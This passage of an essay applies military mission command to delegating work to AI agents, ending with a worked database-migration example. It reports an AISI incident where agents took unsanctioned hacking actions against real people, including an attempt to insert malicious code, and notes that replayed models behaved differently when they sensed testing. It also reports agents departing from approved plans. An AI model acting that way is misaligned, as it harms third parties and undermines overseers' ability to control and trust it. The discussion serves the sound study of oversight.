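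In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) also favour command by intent. Diplomats have long debated "meaningful human control" of weapons, in which a person supervises the machine and can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that an enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and that constant supervision slows the machine down.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a military that pauses for human decisions will lose to one that does not, so people will contribute only the intent. He expects this intent to run to tens of thousands of pages and perhaps become synonymous with the war plan, which would make it much closer to a detailed order than to a mission order. An officer would need about ten working weeks to read 20,000 pages at 300 words a page, whereas the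 U.S. Army wants soldiers to remember the intent. Lacey's reason for the length is that planners can no longer leave out moral limits, as they could when they trusted human commanders to supply them.

Microsoft aims to build AI that stays subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and would have a model fail rather than work around the rules. The US Army's 1941 manual, by contrast, criticized inaction most severely.

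*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that the response to a failed task depend on whether the result can be undone. If the task is reversible, software may hand it to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and critical, the agent must stop or call a person.

These writers disagree partly because they have different settings in mind. Nichols and Hepworth are thinking of units that an enemy can cut off, while an AI agent in an office can usually reach someone by message.

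### What the agent knows

Mission command works best when subordinates know more than their superior. An agent working in a database can inspect every file while the person who approved its plan is asleep. But it may not know why that person chose the plan or which other teams depend on it. Officers learn much of this by working alongside neighbouring units, whereas an agent has only the information people give it and what it can look up.

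An agent's abilities can also be more uneven than an officer's. Nichols cites tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a robotics task rated at 30 hours of human work in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at a hard task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do an easier task of a different kind, and Nichols sensibly wants commanders to qualify agents task by task.

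A short statement of intent also relies on unwritten norms. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of agents that had access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, the most serious of which was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

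The testers had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more transgressive approaches. They also had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. AISI, quoted by Cyber Daily, said it had not been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

More instructions might not have been enough. In October AISI reported on replays of the scenario with the model behind the most serious case. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Similarly, Shattuck's company commanders could explain the plan in a backbrief and still depart from its intent when events changed. An agent's backbrief or its agreement with a long list of rules is therefore weak evidence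 of how it will act under pressure.

People can, however, block an AI agent's actions as well as forbid them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each proposed action against written rules and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. Armies have rarely had anything comparable, apart from the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. An officer can march across a railway that his orders forbid him to cross, but an agent without the password to a database has to find a way around that barrier before it can use the database.

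### Who answers for a mistake

When a human subordinate fails, a superior can retrain, dismiss or punish that person. Nichols points out that an agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so he places all the responsibility on the officer who fielded it. Assigning responsibility becomes harder when agents give tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may carry out any instruction within its "zone of indifference", the range of instructions it follows without scrutiny, making it hard to tell who was responsible.

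A superior also needs to know why an agent changed the plan. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system reorders a force's priorities during an operation. The new list of priorities looks the same whether the system responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. An agent should therefore report the fact that prompted a change and the part of the plan that no longer fits that fact, in a form that somebody can check. The agent's own account is not enough, for the same reason that Tokyo could not rely on the Kwantung Army's reports.

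Some arguments against close control are much weaker for AI agents, such as Prince William's about morale and learning and Aghion and Tirole's about effort. Overruling an agent does not make it more timid later unless the correction stays in its memory or developers use it in training. But the people in charge may lose practice. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders who keep deferring to AI recommendations stop developing the judgement they need to question them.

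### Many copies of one executor

Officers trained at the same schools can make the same mistake, as the Israeli commanders in Sinai did in October 1973, but they still differ in temperament and experience. Thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, so a flaw in it can affect them all at once.

Suppose 500 copies of an agent meet the same situation, and each has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, about ten copies will go wrong, and almost never more than 25. If a single flaw in the model causes the error, there is a 98 per cent chance that none will go wrong and a 2 per cent chance that all 500 will. The average is ten in both cases, but an organisation that can repair ten failures may not survive 500. Having a second copy check the first also helps less than having a second officer check a colleague, because both copies may miss the same error.

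Identical copies are much easier to test, though. Shattuck's 32 decisions left a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 3,200 independent decisions, the margin would be less than two points. A developer could run that many trials on invented emergencies before giving an agent any discretion. It could then correct a flaw in every copy at once.

Such trials have limits. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that remembers past work is no longer quite the system the testers examined. In AISI's replays, newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so good behaviour in a trial may not fully carry over to real work.

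### What users complain about

Users' complaints suggest that agents depart from plans much more often than they keep following outdated ones. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reports of failures in delegated work. In 763 of these, the agent strayed from the expected course, for example by doing something other than the plan the user had approved. Only 35 described an agent failing to adapt when circumstances changed.

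These numbers do not show how often either failure happens. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks, and the facts change in 100 of them. If the agents fail to adapt in 20 per cent of those 100 tasks and depart from a sound plan in 2 per cent of the other 9,900, users will see 20 failures to adapt and 198 departures. Departures would be about ten times as common, even though the agents were ten times as likely to fail when the facts changed.

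People also choose what to post. They don't complain about a departure that saved the job, so these reports have the opposite bias to the Prussian stories, which mostly preserved disobedience that succeeded. Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users examples of each kind of failure and asked which ones they had encountered. The researchers ranked the failures by how many users had encountered them, and this ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by number of Reddit reports (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They used the posts only to find out what kinds of failure occur, and the posts are good evidence for that.

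### When asking is cheap

Under the U.S. Army's rule for departing from orders, subordinates who are unsure whether to ask first should act within the commander's intent. This default makes sense in battle because the radio may not work and an opportunity may pass before the answer comes, so an unnecessary question can do more harm than a sensible mistake.

When an agent can reach someone and has a few hours to spare, an unnecessary question takes a few minutes to answer, while a wrong action may destroy something irreplaceable. The default should then be reversed, and an agent in doubt should ask before it does anything that people cannot easily undo. The users in Mittal and colleagues' study seem to share this preference. They rated the seriousness of needless requests for permission at 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure, although only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.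 Failing to ask before a consequential step was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

When many agents ask questions, they can overwhelm the person who has to answer. Someone who needs three minutes for each question can answer 20 an hour, but 50 agents that each ask once an hour would send 50. Richard and colleagues warn that the person then approves proposals without properly checking them, and the system in effect makes the decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the system has real authority without formal authority. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. If a tired supervisor approves 70 per cent of bad proposals, asking prevents only three mistakes in ten. Agents should therefore save their questions for decisions that depend on something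 the person knows and they do not.

The army's default still applies when an agent cannot reach anyone and waiting does harm. For example, a drone may lose its link over the front, or a security agent may find an intruder copying files. People can make some of these decisions in advance. An article from the National Defense University in Washington proposes building the commander's intent into the software so that the system does not have to stop for approval. A company could similarly authorise its security agent to disconnect one computer but leave the decision to shut down the whole network to a person.

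Command by negation is also harder to use with agents that act quickly. The battalion took an hour to march to the ford, which gave brigade time to object. An agent can delete a database within seconds of announcing that it will, so a veto is useful only if somebody builds in a delay.

### A migration with an incomplete backup

Suppose a chain of clinics needs to move two million patient records to a new system. The manager approves an agent's plan to lock the old database at 10 p.m., copy the records, switch the clinics over at 6 a.m. and then delete the old database. The purpose is to open at 8 a.m. on the new system with every record intact. If anything goes wrong, the clinics will rely on the previous night's backup. At 1:10 a.m., with half the copying done, the agent finds that this backup contains only 1.88 million records and that the backup drive has no room for another backup.

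If the agent follows the plan exactly, it will delete the old database in the morning, and any error in the copy could then mean losing some of the 120,000 missing records for good. If it considers only the purpose, it might make room for a new backup by clearing another team's archive, which it has no authority to do. But stopping at once would leave the old database locked and the new one half full, so the clinics would open without a usable database. An agent under a rule that favors failure, like Microsoft's, therefore needs a way to fail safely.

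*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) adds four options to the usual two of acting and asking: monitoring, deferring, escalating and deliberately refraining. Here the agent can message the person on call and decide how to handle each remaining step by how hard it is to undo.

| Step | Can people undo it? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finish copying the records | Yes, by deleting the copy | Carry on |
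| Switch the clinics over at six | With difficulty, once staff have entered new data | Reopen the old database and postpone |
| Delete the old database | No | Keep it |

The agent can treat silence as consent for the copying, as a US Navy captain does, but it needs explicit approval for the deletion, as under positive release.

The difficult decision is whether to switch. The agent might reason, perhaps correctly, that the old database is itself a complete copy, so the clinics can switch safely as long as nobody deletes it. But the manager may have ordered the migration because the old machine is failing, and wanted a separate backup for that reason. Suppose postponing costs £5,000 and losing records would cost £400,000. Switching without a full backup is then worthwhile only if the chance of loss is below 1.25 per cent, and the agent cannot tell from the database alone whether it is 1 per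 cent or 2.

The person on call may know, and has almost five hours to reply. Waking them might cost £100. The agent should ask whether the old machine is reliable and whether anyone else needs the backup, rather than ask for approval of its own recommendation. Someone who has just woken up could easily say yes without thinking it through. If they haven't replied by six, the agent should reopen the old database, keep the new copy and report what it found.

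Asking the previous afternoon would have been easier still. In a backbrief, the manager could have asked what the agent would do if the backup was incomplete or the copying ran late, and decided then whether the clinics should switch.
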